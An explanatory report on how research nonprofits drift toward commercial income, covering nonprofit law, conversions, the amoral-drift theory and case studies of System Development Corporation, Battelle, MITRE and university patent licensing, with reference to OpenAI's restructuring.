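# How research nonprofits move toward commercial incentives: cases from science and technology, and their bearing on AI safety labs

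## What nonprofit status requires and how organisations move away from it

A nonprofit organisation may earn more than it spends, but it may not pay the surplus to the people who control it. Such organisations, including private universities, hospitals, contract research institutes and software foundations, do much of the scientific and technical research in the United States. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Since the 1950s, some of these organisations have come to depend on commercial income, some have sold their main asset, and some have become companies. Others faced similar pressure and did not change.

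Commercial drift is a gradual shift in an organisation's actual priorities from its stated public purpose toward revenue or investor returns, whether or not its legal form changes. Earning money does not prove drift. Nonprofit hospitals can legally charge for beds, and nonprofit publishers can legally sell books. The law restricts how a nonprofit uses its money and determines who can challenge misuse.

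### The rule against distributing profit

American lawyers call the central rule for nonprofits the non-distribution constraint. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a chapter of the state attorneys general's handbook, describes it as a ban on issuing stock, paying dividends or giving profits to anyone in control. The ban allows reasonable salaries, but no clear line separates a generous salary from a disguised payout. An organisation has to apply separately for tax exemption to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority.

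In a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed an explanation for why people give to, or buy from, an organisation under such a rule. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent Columbia Law Review article, still treats it as the leading economic theory. Suppose a donor gives $100 to send food to a famine abroad. She never sees the food arrive, so she cannot tell whether the shipper spent $100 on it or $40. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. If the shipper is a company, its owners gain $60 by spending only $40. A nonprofit's managers cannot lawfully pocket the difference, so they have less reason to cheat, and she gives to the nonprofit. A family choosing a nursing home for a confused relative is in a similar position. So is anyone who pays for basic research, since years may pass before an outsider can judge whether the work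 was any good.

The theory has critics. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann in the Michigan Law Review, accepts contract failure as part of the explanation for nonprofits that rely on donors, but argues that those built around customers solve a different problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. If the Michigan objection is right, a research body's original reason for being a nonprofit weakens as customers replace donors, even though it remains a nonprofit.

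### Who enforces a charitable purpose

A charity has no shareholders with a financial reason to monitor its managers, and its beneficiaries are usually too indefinite a group to sue. English common law made the attorney general, the Crown's senior lawyer, responsible for this oversight, and The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, traces the modern American role to that office. In most states, according to Carlson and Calder, only the attorney general has standing to pursue misuse of charitable funds. State laws that follow the model nonprofit statute let the attorney general remove directors or ask a court to dissolve the corporation, and they require advance notice of a merger, a dissolution or a sale of significant assets. Federal oversight is more limited, and the IRS has examined fewer exempt organisations over time while their number has grown.

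A California case shows what can go wrong when only one official can enforce a charity's purpose. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths, doctors who put special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton, since 1914. In 1961 a majority of its trustees resolved to turn it into a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued. The attorney general had already reviewed the plan and decided that it would not harm the public interest. Writing for the state's supreme court in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Traynor (1964) held that this was the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. The court left the facts for trial but let the three trustees go ahead with their suit, partly because an attorney general may never hear of misconduct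 inside a charity or may be too busy to act on it.

California has since listed in statute who may sue over a breach of charitable trust: the corporation itself, its members, officers and directors, anyone with a property or contractual interest in the assets, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Debra Turner, a director of a San Diego foundation, sued her four fellow directors over a legal settlement, and six months later they declined to re-elect her. In *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), the court let her continue the suit, because otherwise accused directors could end a lawsuit by voting out the person who brought it.

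Ordinary donors and members of the public are not on that list, but a donor who attached conditions to a gift may be able to sue to enforce them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported a federal ruling that Elon Musk could try to enforce the terms he said he had attached to $38 million of seed money for OpenAI. Four months later, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the charitable-trust claim without ruling on its merits.

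### Changing a purpose, and selling the assets

Charitable assets are property that an organisation must by law use for the charitable purpose for which it received or earned it. A court can redirect them under a doctrine called cy pres. Under the usual test, which appears in the West Virginia Code's *Cy pres* section, the court must find that the original purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, and then choose a use as close as possible to what the giver intended. The New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Cy Pres* section also accepts a purpose that has become obsolete or ineffective. A more lucrative opportunity is not a ground in either state. The New York Community Trust (2024) notes that New York recognises waste as a ground in only one of its two relevant statutes.

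At least in California, a nonprofit cannot abandon its original purpose and spend its assets on another, even a more deserving one. In 1971 the board of Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, for at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million a year later. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor districts. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the appeal judge, Kaus, was willing to assume that the clinics were a desirable cause but still ruled against the board, because the corporation had raised money as a hospital and described itself as one to the tax authorities. It could add clinics, but it could not stop running the hospital and keep the assets.

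A conversion is a transaction that moves a nonprofit's operations or assets into a for-profit company, although the charity itself legally remains a charity. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, describes the process in *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (Bloomberg Law, 2024). The charity sells at fair market value, and the proceeds must permanently serve charitable purposes. If the same people are on both sides of the sale, substitute trustees with no financial interest must negotiate for the charity, and insiders who get the assets for less than fair market value owe federal excise taxes. The proceeds may also go to a different charity. A grant-making body that receives the value of a converted business is called a conversion foundation.

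Fair market value is hard to determine. Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, noted that nobody outside OpenAI could then say which patents, licences and products belonged to the nonprofit, or what it would be worth to the nonprofit to give up control of its subsidiaries. Even a perfect valuation protects only the charity's money, not its purpose. A laboratory can be transferred at a fair price and then stop doing the work its donors paid for, leaving the charity that used to run it with a large endowment and no laboratory. Kaus decided the question of purpose without asking whether the rent was fair.

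### The public benefit corporation

Organisations that leave the nonprofit form, or that want investors from the start, often choose the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that has shareholders and can pay them dividends. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. At least every two years, the board must give shareholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and its results. The company does not have to publish this statement unless its own documents require it.

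The public cannot enforce any of this. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to the people the named benefit is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if together they hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the valuation Bloomberg Government gave for OpenAI at the start of 2026, 2% is worth about $10 billion. Even if shareholders can sue, a director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports scholars' doubts that the form does much to compel directors to honour the mission, though it protects those who want to. Ordinary company law already gives those directors nearly as much freedom to do so.

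### Four routes

An organisation can move away from its purpose without any transaction. Most commonly, it comes to depend on commercial income, keeping its charter and assets but relying on sales, licences or contracts to pay its staff. It can also be captured, meaning that a funder, customer or industry steers it while it remains a nonprofit in law. Dependence and capture often occur together, but a body with ten thousand small customers may depend on them completely without any one of them steering it. A single donor or government agency can also capture a body that sells nothing.

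The sale of an asset is more visible. The charity sells a hospital, a publishing business or a database and continues operating with the proceeds. In a full conversion, its staff and ongoing work also move into a company.

A large sale or a conversion usually requires notice to an attorney general, a valuation and sometimes a court hearing. These steps give someone with no financial stake in the change a chance to block it (an outside veto). Dependence and capture don't trigger this oversight because they build up through budgets and hiring decisions, which no regulator has to approve.

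### Three explanations

The oldest of the three accounts comes from organisation theory. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that because no organisation produces everything it needs, whoever supplies the rest has influence over it. That influence grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to withhold it, and the lack of other suppliers. Managers either comply or try to reduce the dependence by finding new sources, building reserves, or bringing the supplier onto the board. If an institute gets 80% of its budget from one customer, its managers will hire people who suit that customer and drop projects that don't, even without being told to, and after some years it may have little to offer anyone else. The theory also applies to donors and government agencies, so it predicts capture by whoever controls a scarce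 resource, and commercial drift only where that resource is commercial.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, supplied the second explanation, which they call amoral drift. They wanted to know why companies owned by people with ordinary moral concerns so often act as if their owners had none. In their model a company can run "clean" or "dirty". Each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the damage the company does to others, but only if she feels responsible for the decision. She votes for clean when

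λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage.

In their example, a clean company makes $100 and harms nobody, while a dirty one makes $150 and does $60 of damage. Society is better off with the clean company, which produces a net $100 rather than $90. A shareholder prefers the clean company if λ, the weight she puts on harm to others, is above five-sixths, which is the $50 of extra profit divided by the $60 of damage. If her λ is 0.9, she values the dirty option at 150 − 54 = $96, so she votes for the clean one.

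Now a bidder appears who cares only about money. Hart and Zingales describe the offer in symbols, so the prices that follow are only an illustration. Read the profits as millions and divide the company into 100 million shares, each worth $1.00 while the company stays clean. The bidder offers $1.20 for every share, whether or not he ends up with a majority, and announces that if he wins he will force out the remaining holders at $1.10. A small shareholder reasons as follows:

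- If the bid fails, she has sold at $1.20 and can buy back at $1.00. Selling gains her 20 cents.
- If the bid succeeds, she gets $1.20 instead of $1.10. Selling gains her 10 cents.
- Her few shares will almost certainly not decide the result, so she hardly feels responsible for it, and the damage drops out of her sum.

All the shareholders sell, including those who would have voted the bid down. The bidder pays $120 million for a company that will make $150 million once it goes dirty, and outsiders bear $60 million of damage. A well-meaning buyer who tried the reverse would lose $50 million, because the dirty company would sell for $150 million and be worth $100 million after it was cleaned up. Boards that fear a bid like the first one have a reason to make their companies dirty before it arrives.

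Hart and Zingales think the takeover threat is weaker than it was. Delaware rulings have made it difficult for bidders to use the low second price, and poison pills, which are defences against hostile purchases, in effect force bidders to win a vote. They think the remaining problem is directors' mistaken belief that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. A pure nonprofit can't be taken over this way because it has no shares to buy. The argument becomes relevant once a conversion or a for-profit subsidiary has created some. Even then, a charity that holds a controlling block can refuse to sell, as in the Carlsberg arrangement that Hart and Zingales mention.

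*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the third explanation by applying the idea to private companies, which have no crowd of small shareholders. A start-up needs scarce engineers and, in AI, enormous computing power. It has little cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays in equity. Staff and suppliers paid only in cash would tend to prefer a stable, cautious company. Once they hold shares with a huge possible upside, they want growth and will accept more risk to get it. Unlike ordinary investors, these "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, can also halt the work by leaving, so a founder who shields the board from shareholders does not protect it from their pressure.

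This helps explain which way engineers and cloud providers will push, whereas resource dependence explains only why they have leverage. The evidence for it is limited. The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive and he returned within days after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The chapter presents its own reading of those events as speculation. Staff may have acted out of loyalty, or from fear that the company would collapse, as much as for the value of their shares. The remedies it considers are also weak. Share grants could depend on safety results, but they typically pay out after about three years, and some harms may take decades to appear. Debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission would also help, if enough investors were willing to buy it.

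### The case for commercial income

A serious argument for taking commercial money is that some missions cost more than donors will ever give, and an organisation that refuses it may keep its principles but achieve very little. OpenAI has defended its restructuring in these terms, and the argument gets some support from the Harvard chapter, which notes how few investors will put up capital for a social purpose. The Queen of Angels board argued similarly that the hospital was in financial difficulty and that the rent would have paid for free care. Resource dependence theory can even support selling things, since revenue from many customers can free an organisation from one overbearing donor.

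How well the argument holds depends on the facts of each case, especially whether donations fell short and whether the new income funded the original work. It also depends on how the organisation defines its mission. Studying the risks of the largest AI systems costs much less than building them, so a laboratory that decides it must build them needs more capital because of the strategy it chose.

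### Telling drift from growth

A good starting point is Kaus's distinction between adding activities, which is growth, and giving up the primary one, which is not. Rising revenue, more staff and new products are compatible with either. Most cases are less clear than the closing of a hospital. The osteopathic college had always taught conventional medicine alongside osteopathy, so the dispute there was about emphasis, and Traynor treated the change in emphasis as a question of fact. For a research body, the corresponding facts include how many people work on the original problem, what the body publishes and on what terms, and who can use the results.

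Decisions in which purpose and revenue conflicted are better evidence of drift or resistance than any mission statement. An organisation resists when it keeps to its original purpose in practice under commercial pressure, as shown by refused deals, blocked sales or unchanged conduct. Repeatedly making the opposite choices is a sign of drift. A rewritten purpose is weaker evidence, because technology does make old plans obsolete. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer whom Beaty interviewed, saw no problem in a nonprofit changing its plans so long as it reports the change on its tax returns. Timing can help, since a purpose that narrows just after a large investor arrives deserves more suspicion than one that narrowed years earlier.

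The hardest part of identifying drift is knowing what an organisation would have done without the investment. A laboratory that publishes less after accepting investment may have drifted, or its whole field may be publishing less. The best available comparison is with similar organisations that did not take investment.

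## Defence research institutes: System Development Corporation, Battelle and MITRE

System Development Corporation (SDC), a nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, had written software for the US Air Force since 1956. In July 1969 it turned its business into a for-profit company. The trustees kept the charity, renamed it the System Development Foundation and had it hold the new company's shares. OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation produced a similar arrangement. The fullest account is Baum's *The System Builders*, a history the company published in 1981. Baum had worked there since 1958 and mostly sides with management, though he includes many unflattering figures. Stanford University Libraries' archive guide, *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*, covers the foundation.

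### No-bid contracts and what they cost

System Development Corporation (SDC) began inside RAND, a nonprofit research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. In the early 1950s RAND built simulations for training air-defence crews, and the Air Force paid it to develop them further. The same division also came to program SAGE, the computer network for tracking enemy bombers and directing the defence against them. The division soon outgrew RAND, which made it a separate nonprofit in November 1956. In an undated overview from those years, SDC said its purpose was to serve the public welfare and security of the United States, and that its trustees represented the public interest.

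Hardly anyone else could write programs on that scale, so the Air Force gave SDC contracts without asking for bids. SDC earned a fee instead of a profit and spent it mainly on research. The Air Force expected obedience in return, and in 1961 it held up SDC's $28 million budget and demanded a lower fee, the right to approve all research in advance, and a promise that SDC's assets would go to the government if it ever dissolved. SDC borrowed money to get through six months of partial payment, and in the end agreed only to a slightly smaller fee.

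SDC had no guaranteed income. According to Baum, other nonprofits that served the military, such as RAND and MITRE, each had a sponsoring command that paid for a set amount of work every year. SDC sold its software contract by contract. Its president, Melvin Kappler, concluded that it needed more customers, and over five years it submitted 72 competitive proposals and won seven.

In 1963 SDC bid on an Army contract, worth about $30 million, for a command-and-control system. Half a dozen companies complained that a nonprofit with protected contracts was competing against them. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's development command, warned that SDC could not bid against industry and keep its no-bid work. On 27 June SDC heard that it had won, but the next day the Army gave the contract to TRW, a commercial firm. The trustees suspended competitive bidding, and in November, with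 the board siding with the Air Force, Kappler resigned. His successor, Wesley Melahn, announced within weeks that SDC would stay out of competitive bidding.

By then SDC had been captured by a customer, a government department with no interest in profit. Air Force staff drafted a plan to cut SDC's annual revenue from $47 million to about $35 million, and possibly to $20 million as uniformed programmers took over. Revenue stayed at around $50 million a year until 1968, while the staff fell from 4,300 to 3,000. The rest of the software industry was growing by about a quarter every year.

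The Air Force ended SDC's special status for practical reasons. In 1965 an advisory committee found that private firms could now do much of SDC's work, partly because they had hired so many people SDC had trained. In July 1966 the Air Force made SDC an ordinary contractor, free to compete. Two months later it announced that it would put the SAGE work, about half of SDC's sales, out to tender.

SDC won that tender by bidding about $200,000 less than Computer Sciences Corporation, a commercial rival. The new contract cost the Air Force $14.4 million for a more basic service, compared with $25 million the year before. Taxpayers gained from the commercial pressure while SDC was still a nonprofit.

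Over the same period, according to Baum, SDC's basic research on computing theory, artificial intelligence and decision theory gradually gave way to tools that customers could use. In 1968 SDC dissolved the committee of outside advisers, most of them professors, that had overseen its research. A good part of SDC's shift toward commercial work therefore came before it became a for-profit company.

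### The decision to convert

Melahn wanted to offer his staff shares, raise capital to buy other firms, and adopt the tougher business practices of his competitors. Offering shares was urgent because about eighty senior people had left between 1963 and 1967, many of them for software firms whose rising share prices were making their managers rich. Quite a few others left because they found SDC too commercial already, and went to universities or other nonprofits.

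In October 1967 the trustees commissioned a study from the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which recommended two months later that SDC become a profit-making company as soon as possible. The board adopted the plan unanimously in February 1968. The plan still needed the Air Force's consent, because Air Force contracts supplied 80% of SDC's revenue and could not pass to a new company without it. The Air Force Secretary, Harold Brown, was disappointed that the trustees had brought him no alternatives, such as dissolving SDC. He also saw some appeal in leaving SDC as it was, because it seemed to be doing better than the other nonprofits. But he agreed not to oppose a conversion if SDC changed certain terms, above all the price.

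The plan valued SDC at almost $8 million, the value of its assets less its debts in the accounts. Brown expected Congress to call this a giveaway and suggested that only a sale to an outside buyer would establish a fair price. Over the next fourteen months, SDC and Lehman contacted 68 organisations and received offers of $10 million to $50 million. Wells Fargo came closest to buying. On 16 May 1969, ten days before the bank's executive committee was due to vote, six SDC executives resigned to start a data-processing business for one of the other bidders. The committee approved the proposal with misgivings, but the full board rejected it on 2 June.

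The Harvard chapter on amoral drift argues that staff with shares can push a company towards growth by threatening to leave. SDC's staff had this power before they owned any shares. The resignations helped end the Wells Fargo deal, and the trustees converted SDC within a month, without a buyer, because they feared another wave.

On 1 July the charity transferred its operations, contracts and debts to a new company and received all the issued shares in exchange. The company reserved more shares for employee options, enough to give employees 20% of the company if they exercised every option. Trustees could not own shares. Because public contracts had built the business, the charity promised the US Treasury $4 million, half of SDC's book value. It paid $2 million at once, with money borrowed from the company, and was to pay the rest after selling shares. Everything else it received would go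 to scientific, educational and charitable purposes.

### What SDC was worth

Fifteen competitors, calling themselves the Association of Independent Software Companies, lobbied to block the conversion. They argued that the firm, built on no-bid government work, would compete unfairly and had been valued far too low. As evidence they cited Computer Sciences Corporation, which the stock market valued at $250 million.

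Neither side's valuation was reliable. The $8 million figure left out the value of SDC's contracts and of its workforce, which rivals were poaching, and even the lowest outside offer was higher. The $250 million figure dated from the peak of a boom in computer shares, which fell sharply within six months. SDC eventually sold for $98 million in 1980, after tripling its sales.

An error in the valuation harmed the charity less than the argument suggests. The charity had exchanged the business for shares in it, so it still owned whatever the business was worth, apart from the employees' options. A low valuation would hurt it only when it sold. The Treasury was not protected in this way, because its $4 million was a fixed sum based on the book figure. Half of $25 million, the lowest value implied by an offer Lehman made that July, would have been $12.5 million.

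SDC agreed to put its main findings, research results and computer programs from the nonprofit years into the public domain, where competitors could use them. The Air Force then transferred its contracts. Elmer Staats, the head of Congress's audit office, praised the trustees as "extraordinarily responsible".

### Lehman Brothers on both sides

After Wells Fargo withdrew, SDC asked Lehman to assemble a group of investors. Under an agreement of 23 July 1969, the group would buy 25% of the company for $6.25 million, with an option on another 20% for $8 million. Those prices valued all of SDC at $25 million to $40 million, above the average of the earlier offers.

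California's attorney general objected to the deal because Lehman, which had advised SDC to convert in 1967, now stood to profit from its own advice. He alleged no wrongdoing but reserved the right to review the deal indefinitely, which made the shares unattractive to investors. The parties called off the deal at the end of the year. The conversion still went ahead, because the state's corporations commissioner had already approved it and the attorney general's objection was to the buyer.

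The two histories disagree about when this happened. Stanford University Libraries' archive guide puts it at the end of the 1970s, when the trustees had grown tired of waiting to sell their shares. Baum puts it in 1969 and is almost certainly right. He gives the agreement's date and terms, and later events fit his account. The trustees had been acting as temporary directors of the new company until a board could be formed with the investors. They chose a board themselves only after the deal collapsed, and it first met in April 1970. When SDC looked for a buyer again in 1980, its bank was Goldman Sachs. The archive guide, which refers readers to Baum for the company's history, seems to have combined the two searches.

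The objection probably saved the foundation money. Lehman's group could have acquired 45% of the company for $14.25 million. At the 1980 price, that stake was worth about $44 million, a rough figure that ignores the shares issued in between and the interest the foundation could have earned. The fair-market-value rule might not have helped here, because the price was respectable by the standards of the day, but the attorney general noticed the conflict of interest.

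### Eleven years of waiting

The new company started badly. It made a profit of only $130,000 in the year to June 1971, and its staff shrank to about 2,000. That year the board brought in George Mueller, who had run the manned space programme at NASA, the US space agency. He spent nearly $10 million, most of it borrowed, on buying other firms. He also moved the company into complete systems and commercial services, and doubled its revenue to $90 million by 1974.

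Some of this commercial work was clearly useful to the public. SDC had been running an online search service for medical articles for the National Library of Medicine. When the library restricted it to nonprofit users, drug companies asked SDC for a service of their own. SDC opened one in 1973 with three databases. By 1981 the service had more than eighty databases and thousands of subscribers in about forty countries.

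The foundation meanwhile owned most of a company whose shares it could not sell. It planned to offer 400,000 shares to the public on 19 December 1972, at about $15 each. The day before, President Nixon announced that the United States would resume bombing Hanoi. The market fell, the bankers advised waiting, and SDC cancelled the offering. Poor markets ended two more attempts, in 1973 and 1976. The shares paid almost no dividends, so the foundation had little money to give away.

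According to Stanford University Libraries, the Treasury was uneasy about the missing grants and the unpaid $2 million, and the IRS again questioned whether SDC had deserved its exemption in its last nonprofit years. In 1974, to show good faith, the trustees gave 50,000 shares each to the California Institute of Technology, RAND, Stanford and the University of California at Berkeley. Stanford advanced its researchers the money from its own funds, while the other three had to wait for someone to buy their shares.

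In October 1979, the foundation sold 275,000 shares back to the company at $14 each to pay the last $2 million to the Treasury. Ten months later Burroughs, then the second-largest American computer maker, offered $69 a share. If Burroughs would have paid the same total either way, the foundation would have been roughly $2.5 million better off keeping those shares. The loss is smaller than the gap between the two prices implies because the foundation was still the main owner and recovered much of the difference on its remaining shares.

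The sale to Burroughs took effect in January 1981. The foundation received about $66 million, including proceeds from its earlier share sales. Library Systems Newsletter's *Systems Development Foundation expands assets* (1982) reported the gain as more than $60 million and listed the research the foundation would fund.

The trustees had decided to fund the fields in which the nonprofit SDC had worked. They chose eight, including computational linguistics, robotics, neuroscience, unconventional computer designs and computer music. They sent proposals to outside reviewers and favoured important projects that seemed unlikely to find money elsewhere. They chose to spend everything within a few years, believing this would have more effect, and closed the foundation on 30 June 1988. Under SDC's 1956 founding articles, any surplus was to go to RAND or a similar research body if the charity wound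 up. About $7 million went to RAND, which took over the grants still running.

So the charity paid for basic research again, about 15 years after SDC had begun cutting its own basic research. In those years, the public received $4 million, some shares that were hard to sell, and SDC's archives.

### Whether SDC had a choice

According to Stanford University Libraries, the foundation's files contain two interpretations of the change. In SDC's view, the Air Force's 1966 decision pushed a public-service organisation into the market, and its executives then worked out a legal form to suit its new position. The IRS believed that SDC had been acting less and less like a nonprofit even before that decision.

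The 72 competitive bids support the IRS's view. SDC made them while it still had no-bid contracts, and Kappler's ambitions were hardly charitable. He later told Baum that SDC might have grown as big as IBM. But the trustees stopped the bidding in 1963, and for more than two years SDC gave up growth to keep to its public role. The IRS's view therefore fits Kappler's management much better than it fits the board.

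SDC's claim that it could not have survived as a nonprofit is weaker. Its last nonprofit year brought record revenue of $61 million, and it had beaten a commercial rival for its most important contract. But SDC won only $2.6 million of that year's $58 million in orders through competition, and the people who might have won more were leaving. Conversion didn't solve these problems. Two years of layoffs followed, and the recovery came with new management and borrowed money. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a nonprofit could not match the shares other companies were offering its best programmers.

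SDC may not have needed to survive. The Air Force had set it up to do work that no company could do, and by 1965 companies could do it. If the trustees had taken up Brown's idea and wound it up, research would have received about the $8 million on the books, or perhaps more if they had found buyers for parts of the business. Waiting until 1980 produced about $66 million, which is much more even though American prices more than doubled in those years. Judged on money alone, the conversion did well by the public, but this depended on a long delay and on a buyer who paid five times what the shares had sold for the year before.

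### Battelle and the terms of a will

Courts in Ohio also considered how long an organisation that sells research can still count as a charity. Gordon Battelle, an industrialist who died in 1923, left money in his will for a research institute in Columbus. Battelle Memorial Institute opened in 1929 and became one of the largest contract research organisations in the world, paid by companies and government agencies to solve technical problems. Its most profitable venture was xerography, a dry copying process whose inventor, Chester Carlson, had failed to interest large companies in it. Battelle began developing the process in 1944 and licensed it to the firm that became Xerox. The royalties and Xerox shares made the institute rich.

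The litigation ran from 1969 to 1975 and concerned what the will required Battelle to do with its wealth. Battelle settled by agreeing to distribute $80 million to charitable causes, more than SDC's foundation would later raise by selling the company. Part of the money went towards a convention centre in Columbus.

Battelle had not changed its legal form or sold its business, the events that usually bring in a regulator. It could still be challenged because its founder had left written instructions against which a court could measure its conduct. SDC's stated purpose of serving public welfare and security, by contrast, was so broad that almost any software contract would have satisfied it. Battelle's settlement dealt only with the money, and the institute remained a nonprofit and went on doing research for paying clients.

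### MITRE and the ban on competing

MITRE, like SDC, came out of the SAGE project. In 1958, some of the engineers who had worked on SAGE at Lincoln Laboratory, the defence laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved to MITRE, a new nonprofit, to continue as the Air Force's systems engineers. MITRE advised on what to buy and how the parts should fit together, while SDC delivered software. This difference mattered once industry began to complain, because less of MITRE's work competed with what companies might want to sell.

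MITRE now runs federally funded research and development centres, for which the US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, set special terms. An agency may sponsor such a centre to meet a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well. The centre gets unusual access to government plans and to other companies' confidential data. In exchange, it must work in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsor. Its agreement with the sponsor must also bar it from competing with ordinary firms for federal contracts, except contracts to run such a centre.

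The reasoning behind these rules is close to what SDC's rivals said in 1963. An adviser that has read everybody's confidential designs would have an unfair advantage in a bid, and one with its own products to sell would give suspect advice. The rules would have barred Kappler from bidding for the Army's system, but he would also have had less reason to bid, because the sponsor commits to a long-term relationship in return for the restriction. SDC had no such commitment while it was under the ban after 1963.

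Under the rules, the ban need not cover the rest of an organisation that operates a centre. Battelle, for example, runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the Department of Energy while other parts of the institute sell research to any paying client. MITRE had also built up work for government clients outside its centres. In 1996 it moved that work into a separate nonprofit, Mitretek Systems (later renamed Noblis), and kept the centres it ran for the Defense Department and the Federal Aviation Administration.

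SDC had faced the same conflict between privileged access and open competition, and resolved it by giving up the privileged access and then its nonprofit form, whereas MITRE gave up the competitive business. No investors came in on either side of the split and no executives acquired shares, so nobody had to value the assets. MITRE's restraint owed a good deal to the purchasing rules, though, not just to its character. An organisation with no government sponsor would have had to replace the income some other way.

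This position makes MITRE dependent on a few federal agencies. An agreement for a centre lasts at most five years, and the sponsor must review the need for the centre before renewing. Congress also limits how many staff-years of work the Defense Department may buy from its centres each year. If a sponsor loses interest, MITRE can't make up the loss by outbidding a software company the way SDC did in 1967.

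## Universities and the licensing of research

American research universities get their money from students, donors, state governments and many federal agencies, so few have had a single customer with as much power over them as the Air Force had over SDC. Even so, they have sold rights to their discoveries for more than a century. For much of that time they left the sales to separate charities, partly because some scientists feared how the income would affect universities.

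### Patents at arm's length

Shortly before the First World War, Frederick Cottrell, a chemist at the University of California, developed a device that used an electric charge to pull dust and acid mist out of factory smoke. He wanted the profits to pay for research, but he did not want a university to own the patents. He later explained that trustees are always looking for money, and that if one university profited from patents, others would copy it and become more commercial and secretive. In 1912 he gave his patents to Research Corporation, a new nonprofit in New York that licensed them and spent the income on research grants. From 1937 it also handled patents for universities, beginning with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

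In the 1920s Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, found that exposing food to ultraviolet light gives it vitamin D, which prevents the bone disease rickets. A group of alumni set up the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) in 1925 to license his patents and pass the proceeds to the university. WARF was legally separate from the university, which kept professors out of the bargaining, but it was not neutral. It refused to license the process to makers of margarine, which many poor families ate and which competed with Wisconsin's butter. A federal appeals court criticised this refusal in the 1940s, in a ruling that also found the patents invalid.

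### What the Bayh-Dole Act changed

Before 1980, the federal government usually kept the patents on research it had paid for, and a university that wanted them had to negotiate with each agency. Companies had little interest in spending years developing a product from a patent that any rival could also license. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities, other nonprofits and small firms keep these patents and license them, exclusively if they chose. A nonprofit must share the royalties with the inventors and, after expenses, spend the rest on research or education.

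The government kept some rights, which GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes. The most important are "march-in" rights, which let the agency that funded an invention make the patent's owner license it to another company, or issue the licence itself. The agency must first show that the owner is not bringing the invention into use, that a health or safety need is going unmet, or that the owner or licensee has broken rules on public use or American manufacturing.

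Agencies have received about a dozen requests to use this power, most of them about the price of drugs or other medical products, and have refused them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that can cost $178,000 a year without insurance. Three patents covering the drug came from federally funded work at the University of California. The Department of Health and Human Services refused the last Xtandi request in 2023, saying that patients could already get the drug and that proceedings would take too long to bring the price down. The university and the other owners of royalty rights in Xtandi had sold those rights in 2016 for $1.14 billion.

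A draft federal guideline from December 2023 would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to march in. According to GAO, about 91% of the nearly 52,000 public comments supported it, but every university that commented opposed it. The universities warned that companies would stop licensing their inventions. They may be right, and patients would lose out if drugs went undeveloped, but universities also earn more when a licensed drug sells at a high price. Two years later, the agencies still had not agreed on a final version.

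### From disclosure to licence

A researcher who makes a potentially useful discovery has to report it to the university's licensing office, often called a technology transfer office. The office judges whether anyone would pay for the invention, decides whether to apply for a patent, and looks for a company to license it. The company may pay an upfront fee, further sums when the product reaches agreed milestones, and a royalty on sales. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction*, report that in 2003 the average office received 78 invention disclosures and filed 40 new patent applications.

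Some academic inventions bypass university licensing offices. Companies owned or part-owned 342 of the 1,372 patents that Azoulay and colleagues traced to academic life scientists. Some of those 342 probably came from legitimate consulting.

The same economists give 40% of gross income as a typical share for the inventor. WARF pays less under rules in force since July 2026, with inventors receiving $200,000 from a licence that brings in $1 million. Their laboratory, department and dean's office get $50,000 each, which they must spend on research and related scholarship. WARF keeps the remaining $650,000 and also makes grants to the university.

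### A licensing office's budget

In 2001, Campbell and Bendavid surveyed licensing directors at the 100 universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research (*Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in Genetics and the Life Sciences*, 2003). The offices of the 79 who replied had, on average, five professional staff, a budget of $1.2 million and revenue of $5.8 million. If an office with these averages paid inventors 40% of its revenue, or $2.3 million, and its budget covered all other costs, it had about $2.3 million left for the university.

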